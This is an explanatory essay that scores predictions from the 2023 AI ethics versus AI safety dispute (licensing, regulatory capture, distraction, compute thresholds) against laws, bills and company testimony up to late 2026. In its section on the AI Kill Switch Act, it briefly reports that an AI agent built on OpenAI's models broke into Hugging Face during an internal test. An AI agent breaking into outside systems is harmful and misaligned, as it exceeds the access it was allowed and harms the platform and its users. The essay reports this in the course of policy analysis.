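# How the predictions made in the 2023 dispute between AI ethics and AI safety researchers turned out

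## What each side predicted in 2023, and how a prediction can be scored

In 2023, AI ethics and AI safety researchers argued publicly over which dangers of artificial intelligence deserved attention. AI ethics researchers study the harms of systems already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. AI safety researchers try to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI, including the loss of human control and misuse that could kill on a mass scale. The tension between them was some years old, but the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave both groups a much larger audience. In arguing for their priorities, people on each side made predictions about Congress, the AI market and the abilities of AI models. By October 2026, enough has happened to check many of those predictions.

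### Two open letters and a reply

The dispute became public with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale technological risk. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The signatories included Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. By September, more than 30,000 people had signed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

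The letter's first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues criticised ever-larger language models. A "stochastic parrot" is a program that strings likely words together without understanding them. In a reply published on 31 March by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023), the four objected that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way: companies exploiting workers and taking data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted a law that would require developers to disclose their training data and model architectures and hold them accountable for what their products produce.

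On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signatories Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 names and remarked that few people from the leading laboratories had signed the March letter. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, had not signed the new statement.

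Once company heads joined the warnings, critics could ask why they would warn the world about a product while racing to build it. Bender answered the same day in a tweet that Goudarzi (2023) quoted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. She wrote that "AI bros" were shouting "Look a monster!" to distract from data theft, energy use and bias.

The two sides overlapped, so the outcome of a prediction reflects on the person who made it and only loosely on a camp. The pause letter's signatories included Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Gary Marcus, a long-standing sceptic about language models. The philosopher Seth Lazar was also an early signatory, according to Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*. The Stochastic Parrots authors agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media. In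 *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) argued that one of the root differences was how likely people thought AI systems were to slip out of human control. They found agreement on much else, as both sides wanted strong regulation and doubted that technology companies took their responsibilities seriously.

### What the critics expected

Three terms recur in the critics' claims. Licensing means requiring developers to get government permission before building or releasing a powerful model. Regulatory capture means that regulated companies shape regulation to serve themselves, for instance by shutting out competitors. The distraction claim is that focusing on extinction takes attention, money or law-making away from present harms, which are those that deployed AI systems already cause.

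All three appear in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in October 2023. The article was about Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Through a new non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, the foundation was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators the majority leader relied on for AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow, and so did Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed a licensing framework with Josh Hawley.

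Open Philanthropy had also given the think tank RAND more than $15 million that spring for work on AI and biosecurity. In April a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, had circulated a licensing proposal that he claimed to have shared with about 40 congressional staff. The foundation had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Horizon's director replied that the programme pursued no particular policy goals and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risk. Politico documented money and access but named no provision that a fellow had put into a bill. In *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Lazzaro (2023) nonetheless took the story as a reminder of how exposed government is to special interests.

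Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, made the clearest prediction about licensing. She told Politico that only "a subset of companies" would be able to comply, so a licensing regime would entrench existing monopolies and the importance of a few firms, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had reached a similar conclusion in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argued that licensing would fail because malicious developers would ignore it and the cost of training a model of a given ability keeps falling. Training an image classifier to the same performance became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019, and they put the cost of training Falcon, then among the best open models, at under $1 million. At most, licensing would delay the problem by a few years. It would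 also leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models. Thousands of applications would then share the same security flaws, and a job applicant rejected by one model might face the same model at every employer. They added that the lobbying for licences "can be seen as regulatory capture", and that licensed companies could later dismiss critics as uninformed outsiders.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University and co-author of the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that lawmakers have a very short attention span for technology and predicted that "we get one shot and then Congress is going to stop paying attention". If advocates used that chance on extinction, no attention would be left for the systems already in use. Raji thought lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. The workers who filter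 model outputs and the gig workers struggling to pay their bills were central to the Stochastic Parrots team's reply, so the team would have added labour to Raji's list.

The distraction claim has two versions, which need different evidence. Bender's tweet was about companies' motive, claiming that they talk of monsters to hide what they are doing. Raji's worry was about effect, and it could come true even if every warning was sincere. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who signed the pause letter and places himself mostly on the safety side, explained what the effect depends on in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). If the public has a fixed amount of attention for AI's dangers, ethics loses whatever attention safety gains. But publicity for one field may increase the total, and enough of the increase may go to the other field that it gains attention overall.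 Venkatasubramanian's one-shot argument assumes a fixed amount, at least for Congress. Häggström regarded which of these happens as an empirical question, which seems right.

The critics also made a claim about the technology. Bender and Alex Hanna, director of research at DAIR, wrote in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that language models have no understanding of the text they produce, "let alone the ability to reason". They compared the models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toy that gives stock answers to any question. OpenAI had claimed that GPT-4 could solve problems absent from its training data; Bender and Hanna answered that nobody could test this while the company kept the data secret. (The magazine printed this version in February 2024, but its targets are the statement and the company reports of 2023.)

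### The capture charge from outside the ethics camp

Some of the loudest accusations of regulatory capture came from people outside AI ethics. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, called AI licensing a "colossally dumb idea" that would "crush innovation", as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported in October. Business Insider quoted him as saying that large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source models, so they were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction".

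In a post of 29 October, which DailyAI reproduced, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and attempted regulatory capture. He warned that if governments regulated open-source AI out of existence, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control what people see and read. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* gives a milder version of this forecast, that premature regulation could strengthen the dominance of the big firms. Fortune (2023) noted in September that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had also complained of regulatory capture.

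These men wanted less regulation of AI development. Raji wanted more regulation, of a different kind, as did Bender, Gebru and their Stochastic Parrots co-authors. The accusers had interests too, since Meta's strategy rested on open models and Andreessen invests in technology companies. The accusation also fits some of the accused better than others. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had tweeted in June that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners", according to Politico.

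### What the safety side expected

The safety side's best-known prediction was that AI would improve quickly. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote that they assumed artificial general intelligence, a system competitive with the best humans at almost any task, was possible "and sooner than many expected", though they said they might be wrong. In its newsletter the week after the extinction statement, the Center for AI Safety quoted OpenAI's view that AI might conceivably "exceed expert skill level in most domains" within ten years. It also quoted Hinton, who had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more and no longer did. These statements are hedged, and OpenAI's ten years run to 2033, so until then only the pace of improvement can be scored.

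The safety side contradicted Raji on the burden of regulation. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, told Politico that rules for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) would put "unique hurdles and costs" on companies with vast resources. He said start-ups and independent researchers would gain by comparison, because they build less dangerous systems and would not have to comply.

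Levine and Raji could each be right about a different rule. If a rule applies only above a set amount of training computation, called a compute threshold, a firm far below it pays nothing, as Levine expected. But a firm that hopes to grow past the threshold faces a cost that OpenAI can absorb more easily, as Raji argued. Who is right therefore depends largely on where lawmakers set the threshold and whether they require a report or a permit.

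People on the safety side also denied that the two sets of risks compete. The staff of the Future of Life Institute called them "not mutually exclusive" and pointed to their own support for measures against present harms, such as the EU's AI Act. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in its press release for confronting immediate and future risks together. The center argued in its newsletter that this was practical because some remedies address both. For example, making developers legally liable for harm would cover copyright infringement as well as chemical weapons. RAND's spokesman told Politico that analysts could and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside the others. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders sided with the ethics researchers and thought the kind of rules Altman wanted would protect the leading firms, but even they granted in Schneier on Security's *AI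 Risks* that a civilisation can tackle more than one problem at a time.

The last safety-side claim concerns the companies. The Future of Life Institute's staff noted that leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had acknowledged the risks and called for regulation. They believed these leaders would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to carry on, and that a public commitment by all the laboratories would relieve that pressure. Altman gave some support to this belief in May 2023, when he told the Senate that he favoured government intervention. But supporting regulation in general is easy, so the test is how a company behaves once legislators have written a particular bill.

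### Forecasts, criticisms and the rules for scoring them

Few of these people set out to make forecasts. Venkatasubramanian and LeCun did say what they thought would happen. Raji and Levine made conditional forecasts that a certain kind of firm would gain if government introduced a certain kind of rule. Bender and Hanna were making criticisms. The claim that a model cannot reason describes the model as it is now, and readers infer from it that models will keep failing at unfamiliar problems. "Not mutually exclusive" is weaker still as a forecast, because something possible may never happen. When a forecast is only implied by a criticism and turns out wrong, that counts against the inference, but the criticism may still be right.

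Bristow and colleagues urged both sides to test their contested claims empirically where they could. A claim can be tested only if events could show it to be false. The table gives a testable version of each claim.

| Claim | Who made it | Kind | Version that events can contradict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenchment | Raji in Politico; Kapoor and Narayanan in AI as Normal Technology | Conditional forecast | Where a government licenses AI developers, fewer firms build frontier models |
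| One shot | Venkatasubramanian in Politico | Forecast | Congress legislates on AI once, on extinction, and leaves present harms without a law |
| Distraction | DAIR; Raji in Politico | Part forecast, part criticism | Bias, labour and privacy get less attention, money or law than they would have had without the extinction warnings |
| Reasoning as hype | Bender and Hanna in Scientific American | Criticism | Language models keep failing at problems absent from their training data |
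| Capture | Ng in Business Insider; LeCun in DailyAI | Accusation, with a forecast | Large AI companies lobby for licensing, and the resulting rules shut out open models |
| Fast progress | Future of Life Institute; Hinton and OpenAI, as the Center for AI Safety quoted them | Hedged forecast | Capabilities rise faster than most forecasters expected in 2023 |
| Burden on the richest | Levine in Politico | Conditional forecast | Frontier rules bind the largest developers and spare small ones |
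| Both at once | Future of Life Institute; Center for AI Safety | Claim of possibility | The same governments act on catastrophic risks and on present harms |
| Companies accept rules | Future of Life Institute | Implied forecast | Companies that acknowledged the risk support binding rules once a specific bill exists |

Each claim gets two scores, one for the end of 2025 and one for the end of 2026, because laws and AI models developed quickly enough that a verdict could change within a year. The second score uses evidence up to early October 2026, so events later that year could still alter it.

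At each date, we can ask whether the predicted event happened and whether it happened for the reason the author gave. People often predict an outcome correctly but for the wrong reason, and getting the reason right matters more when the prediction is used to guide policy.

Each question gets one of four verdicts. "Borne out" means events matched the restated claim. "Partly" means they matched a substantial part of it, or matched it in some places but not others. "Not borne out" means the claim had a fair chance to come true and did not. "Cannot be tested" means the prediction depended on a condition that never arose, its deadline has not yet passed, or no available evidence can isolate the cause it claimed. For example, Raji's prediction about licensing stays untested if no government ever licenses AI developers, however concentrated the industry becomes.

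Venkatasubramanian's one-shot prediction shows how the scoring rules work. The predicted outcome is that Congress passes no significant law on bias, labour or privacy in AI. The predicted mechanism is that attention to extinction risk uses up the one opportunity to legislate. Both are borne out if, by the scoring date, Congress has passed a law on catastrophic risk, ignored present harms and moved on to other business.

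Suppose instead that Congress has passed neither kind of law. He was then right that present harms would go without a law, but Congress didn't pass one on extinction instead. Whether he was right about the cause depends on why the bills on present harms failed. If committees spent their hearings on extinction and ran out of time for anything else, he was partly right. If industry lobbying defeated the bills, or a majority opposed any AI regulation, he was wrong. And if Congress returns to AI repeatedly, passing a law on one present harm one year and taking up frontier models the next, the premise that it has only one chance to regulate AI is false, whatever the laws contain.

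## Laws and bills: whether licensing of AI developers came about

By 1 December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union required AI developers to hold a licence. The EU and several American states had passed rules on frontier models, but those rules oblige companies to disclose, test and report. Some members of Congress were by then proposing much stronger measures, including a system of licences that the critics of 2023 might almost have designed themselves. (For bills, the second score uses evidence up to 1 December, since several of them changed during the autumn.)

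### How a licence differs from other rules

A regulator can refuse a licence but has to accept a complete registration form, in which a company gives its name and some other details. Reporting rules require a company to hand over or publish information, such as test results and accidents. Audit rules require it to let an outsider check its claims. A power to block lets the government halt a model it judges dangerous, but the company may go ahead until the government acts.

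If the agency does nothing, a model that needs a licence stays off the market, while a model the agency only has the power to block goes on sale. This is the easiest way to tell the two systems apart, since they can look a lot alike.

Raji's argument about entrenchment, which Kapoor and Narayanan shared, is strongest against licensing. Waiting a year for official approval hurts a start-up relying on its latest funding round more than it hurts Google. Reporting and audit requirements also cost money, but a newcomer can meet them without anyone's permission.

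### The record to the end of 2025

The critics were arguing against a real proposal. In a framework published in September 2023, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed an independent body to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. It would have audited applicants and required companies to have programmes for risk management, pre-release testing and incident reporting to keep their licences. But the senators also wanted licensing to cover models used in high-risk settings such as facial recognition, so even this plan was partly about present harms.

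Congress never enacted it. In September 2025 the two senators introduced a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have required developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying them. That bill had also not passed by the end of the year. Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026) noted in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Congress had made little progress on regulating AI. It did pass a defence act with provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI systems.

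The European Union got further. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and every provider must document its model and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps. The provider of such a model must also notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model adversarially, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

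Developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, but the Commission can later restrict it or order its recall. The Act has no revenue test, so a small firm that crosses the threshold has the same duties as Google. But a training run of that size costs millions of dollars, so few small firms will reach it.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing the stricter SB 1047. The law applies to developers of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations. They must publish a report when they release a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and then follow it. The law protects whistleblowers and carries fines of up to $1 million per violation. Once a developer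 has published the required documents, it can release a model without the state's approval.

New York came closer to restricting releases. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, although the developers themselves would have made the first judgement about that risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on the understanding that amendments would bring it into line with California's law, and those amendments removed the ban. From January 2027, the law will mainly require developers to make disclosures, report incidents and register with a new state office.

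China is the one partial exception outside the West. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require public services that could sway opinion to pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator. In practice this works much like permission to launch. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, and Chinese companies went on to build many of the world's best open models. The scheme did not result from the extinction warnings, and it is weak evidence against entrenchment because it mainly controls content and may be easier to satisfy than a safety licence would be.

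At the end of 2025, the forecast that extinction warnings would bring licensing had **not come true** in the United States or the EU. The warnings may well have influenced the subject of the new laws, since SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal with catastrophe and contain little about bias or wages. But legislators chose to require disclosure rather than licensing. Raji's own forecast depended on a government licensing developers, so it **cannot be tested** on American evidence.

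Levine's forecast about the burden was **borne out** in California and New York, where the laws use revenue tests to put the heaviest duties on the richest companies. It was largely borne out in Europe too, where the compute threshold targets those companies less precisely.

### The federal proposals of 2026

Illinois added a third state law, SB 315. In June, DLA Piper expected Governor JB Pritzker to sign it soon (*Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026), and by July a congressional summary listed it among the state statutes. It resembles the other two laws, but DLA Piper pointed out that it is the only one to require third-party audits. The audits raise the cost of compliance but don't require anyone to apply for a permit.

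The bigger change was in Washington, where five measures appeared between July and October.

| Measure | Whom it covers | Permission needed first? | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with two heavier tiers for big spenders | No, but the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model | Not enacted; a sponsor was rewriting it on 1 December |
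| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year | No, but Homeland Security could order a shutdown | In committee on 26 November |
| Senate draft | Models with the most advanced capabilities | No, but the government could block a release | No published text by 14 September |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | No | Signed 29 September; voluntary |
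| National AI Charter | Every "AI company", a term not yet defined | Yes | A framework, not a bill, on 28 November |

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed of these. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). On a quick read, two of its provisions look like the licensing Raji feared.

Under the registration provision of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The developer renews it every year and pays a fee, and the provision gives the official who receives it no grounds for refusal. The penalty for not having a current statement on file is $10,000 a day, a small sum for a company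 of this size.

The bill also contains actual licences, but for auditors. The largest developers would have to hire an "independent verification organisation" to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, and these organisations would need a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce. To get one, an auditor would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. It could lose the licence if models it verified proved badly protected, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The duty to hire an auditor would start a year after the first auditor with room for a client gets its licence, so that a shortage of auditors does not become a hidden barrier to new models.

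The definition of a large developer changed as the bill developed. A draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June applied the main duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill lowered the revenue threshold to $50 million but added a second condition, at least $1 billion in spending on AI development. It measures both over three years. Developers must hire a licensed auditor once they reach $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

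A start-up that trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP on less than a billion dollars would therefore have to publish a report with each new model and notify the government of any critical safety incident within 72 hours. It would be exempt from the audits, the framework and the registration.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the provision with real force over releases, an emergency power. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, which is far short of extinction. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The company could demand a hearing at which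 the Secretary would have to justify the order, whereas licensing would require the company to justify the model.

The bill got less far than its sponsors hoped. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte wanted a hearing in November and thought a floor vote was possible in December. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), citing Politico, reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. The July version would have overridden the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois where they overlap with it. Trahan's new version would override only weaker state laws and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help to build their successors.

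The AI Kill Switch Act would do less and would rarely affect newcomers. Companies would have to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it after certain incidents. Defying an emergency order would cost a company up to $20 million a day. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

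Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems offered to outsiders and incidents that occur outside structured testing. It might therefore not cover the Hugging Face breach that prompted it, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model.

The Senate draft may be the closest of the federal bills to a licence, depending on its wording. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe releases. Companies could challenge a block in court. Klobuchar also wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. The power to block would in effect be a licence only if companies had to wait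 for those tests to finish before releasing a model.

The White House took the opposite approach. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on what Trump calls "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary agreement in which each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check those controls, hire an external evaluator and set up an independent board committee. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

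The accord does not bind companies that did not sign it. But the signatories will meet regularly to set standards, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the document names neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a common testing method. If Congress later wrote those standards into law, six incumbents would have drafted the rules for their future competitors, which would be a fairly pure case of regulatory capture even without licensing.

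Some proposals are stricter than licensing. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban the release of superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until Congress had created an agency to protect the public. The pause would apply to incumbents too, so the bill could entrench them only once the agency started deciding who could resume.

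### Jayapal's charters

On 1 October, Pramila Jayapal, a progressive Democrat from Seattle, proposed licensing AI companies. Under her plan, every AI company would need a federal charter to do business in the United States, much as a national bank does (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI*, 2026).

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a bill under which a new authority would charter AI companies worth less than $1 billion, while larger ones would need approval from Congress. Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years. High-risk systems would have to pass tests in government facilities and win federal approval before release. The government could revoke the charter of a company that behaved especially badly,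 which Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* likened to a corporate death penalty.

Much of the rest addresses the kinds of complaints the Stochastic Parrots team made. A union representative, a public-interest advocate and a safety specialist would sit on each company's board. Companies would have to bargain with their workers, and could not make employees train the systems meant to replace them. Companies would also have to get permission to use copyrighted work and pay for it. No company could own both AI infrastructure and AI systems, or run a search engine or social network alongside its models.

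Jayapal nevertheless cited extinction warnings in arguing for a charter bill full of remedies for present harms. In September, she hosted a hearing on surveillance, where the witnesses included Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society. According to News India Times' *Congresswoman Jayapal Hosts Hearing On Big Tech And Surveillance AI*, Jayapal told the hearing that researchers and even company heads now believed AI could lead to human extinction. She then announced that she would soon release the bill.

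The charter is the opposite of the capture the critics feared. Google would have to give up either its chips and data centres or its models, and could not keep its search engine alongside them. Kapoor and Narayanan had worried about the small group of companies that profit from AI by building it into their own products, selling access to models or selling chips. Jayapal's plan targets that concentration, although it leaves open how the separation would apply to particular companies.

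It is less clear that the proposal would prevent entrenchment. Raji's point about the cost of compliance holds no matter who writes the rule. A start-up would need a charter, a chief safety officer and quarterly safety certificates that its executives sign under penalty of perjury. If it reached a value of $1 billion, it would need Congress to vote for it, and a company with a long-established lobbying office would find that easier. The break-up rules might create more openings for newcomers than the charter requirement closes, but nobody can say until somebody defines "AI company" and writes the bill.

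The forecast of licensing was therefore **not borne out** in 2026, as in 2025, and Raji's claim about its effects still **cannot be tested**. Licensing has become a more serious possibility because Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. But unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, and a Republican president can still use his veto. The critics' objections in 2023 may also have helped make their own forecast fail by putting legislators off licensing.

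### Whether compute thresholds leak

Kapoor and Narayanan's second argument, that falling training costs would make licensing ineffective within a few years, applies equally to reporting rules with a compute threshold. Eventually too many people can afford to train a model with a given capability for any government to police them all.

If a capability needs *C* training operations today and training becomes *g* times more efficient each year, it will need *C* / *g*ᵗ operations after *t* years. For a model exactly at the 10²⁶ threshold, the requirement would fall after three years by a factor of 27 if efficiency triples each year, or by a factor of 216 if it increases sixfold each year.

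| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after three years | Years until it needs less than 10²⁵ | Size compared with Falcon's training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 4.3 | about 80 times |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 | about 15 times |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1.3 | about 2 times |

The example in AI as Normal Technology implies the slowest rate, since a 44-fold saving on image classifiers over seven years is 1.7-fold a year. Language models seem to have improved faster. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in the field, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. Their plausible range was about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold, so a sixfold gain is slightly above that range.

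These figures can be converted into money using Falcon, the open model from the same essay. Its developers used 384 Nvidia chips for 60 days, or roughly 2.5 × 10²³ operations if the chips ran at 40 per cent of their rated speed. The essay estimated that this run cost under $1 million. If so, an ability that today requires training at the 10²⁶ threshold would cost no more than $15 million to reproduce at 2023 prices after three years of threefold annual gains, and about $2 million after three years of sixfold annual gains. Cheaper chips would lower both figures.

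A model below the EU's compute threshold has already matched an earlier one above it. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the threshold. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, an open model that matched or beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. DeepSeek's published figures, 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens of text, imply about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is a third of the EU's threshold and a sixth of GPT-4's total, which means the compute needed for similar test results fell by a factor of just under three a year. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI never published GPT-4's training compute and tests don't measure everything a model can do.

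Open models let a capability spread even faster, because anyone can download a finished model without paying to train it. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. That is far less than Kapoor and Narayanan's "few years", though the two figures measure slightly different things. Only a few well-funded companies release these models, and some of the models may exceed a threshold. A government could still identify the developers, but not everyone who downloads the models.

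Defenders of thresholds reply that regulators can keep raising them, so that the rule always applies to the newest and most capable models, which are the most likely to have dangerous abilities nobody has seen before. Small firms training models no more capable than older ones stay exempt. This is a good answer for a rule meant to give early warning, and it is why falling costs weaken a reporting law less than they weaken a ban on proliferation.

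Raising the threshold doesn't address worries about a fixed ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon. That ability stays just as dangerous when it becomes cheap, and a higher threshold lets models that have it escape the rules sooner. The FRONTIER Act has this problem because it requires the Under Secretary to consider advances in efficiency when reviewing the threshold, which would often be a reason to lower it, but only allows the Under Secretary to raise it. The EU's law is better designed here, since the Commission can adjust its threshold in response to such advances and can also single out a dangerous model that falls below it.

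Kapoor and Narayanan's narrow claim that fixed thresholds leak within a few years was **borne out** for the European threshold by the end of 2025. The claim **cannot be tested** yet for the 10²⁶ threshold in the American laws, because the first models thought to exceed it appeared only in 2025. Kapoor and Narayanan also warned that enforcing a threshold against developers who refuse to cooperate would take extraordinary powers of surveillance. No government has tried this, and the American and European laws still rely on companies to report that they have crossed the threshold.

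## Lobbying and testimony: what the AI companies asked for

Ng and LeCun predicted rules that would favour large AI companies, and accused the companies of spreading fear to get them. If that was the plan, the companies should have asked for such rules, kept asking, and backed a suitable bill when a legislature wrote one. Their testimony and positions on bills show whether they did.

### Altman's two testimonies

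On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement appeared with his signature, Sam Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness which reforms they would make if they could rule for a day. According to the US Senate's official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman first proposed a regulator that would license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke a developer's licence for breaking the rules. He also wanted independent audits and safety tests that a model must pass before release. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether AI tools should need a licence, Altman replied, "We've been calling for this."

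Altman's licensing proposal is the best evidence for the capture charge, but it was narrower than it sounded. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licences because of the approach to artificial general intelligence, which he thought might take a long time, and not because of what existing models could do. OpenAI's written answers after the hearing, which *AI labs' statements on governance* (2023) collects, also limited licensing to future generations of the most capable models. Such a licence would have placed no burden on OpenAI at first, but it also would not have restricted the open models that were competing with OpenAI at the time.

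Two years later, on 8 May 2025, Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee. Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be if the United States required government approval before release, as he said Europe did. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman answered (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). He was unenthusiastic even about technical standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, saying "I don't think we need it" but that it could be helpful. When Brian Schatz asked whether companies could regulate themselves, Altman said no. He said that "some policy is good", but that he had grown more afraid of policy going too far.

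Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, warned the same committee against pre-approval. In May 2023 he had published a plan for governing AI that included licences for the most capable models.

Altman's case for licences should have become stronger by 2025, because OpenAI's models were much more capable. He could say that he never contradicted himself, since he had proposed licences only for future systems and Cruz was asking about AI in general, but I don't find that a convincing defence of the policy change. The political setting had also changed, from several senators inviting him to support an agency in 2023 to the committee's chairman inviting him to condemn one in 2025.

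OpenAI may have wanted a protective licence in 2023 and given up when a new administration had no interest in granting one, as someone who believes the capture charge could argue. If so, capture was a plan that one or two companies held briefly, which is much less than LeCun alleged.

### The companies never agreed on licensing

Google told the government in 2023 that existing regulators should oversee AI in their own fields, with advice from NIST, and that it did not want a "Department of AI". At Altman's first hearing, IBM's Christina Montgomery also opposed a new agency, which visibly astonished Graham.

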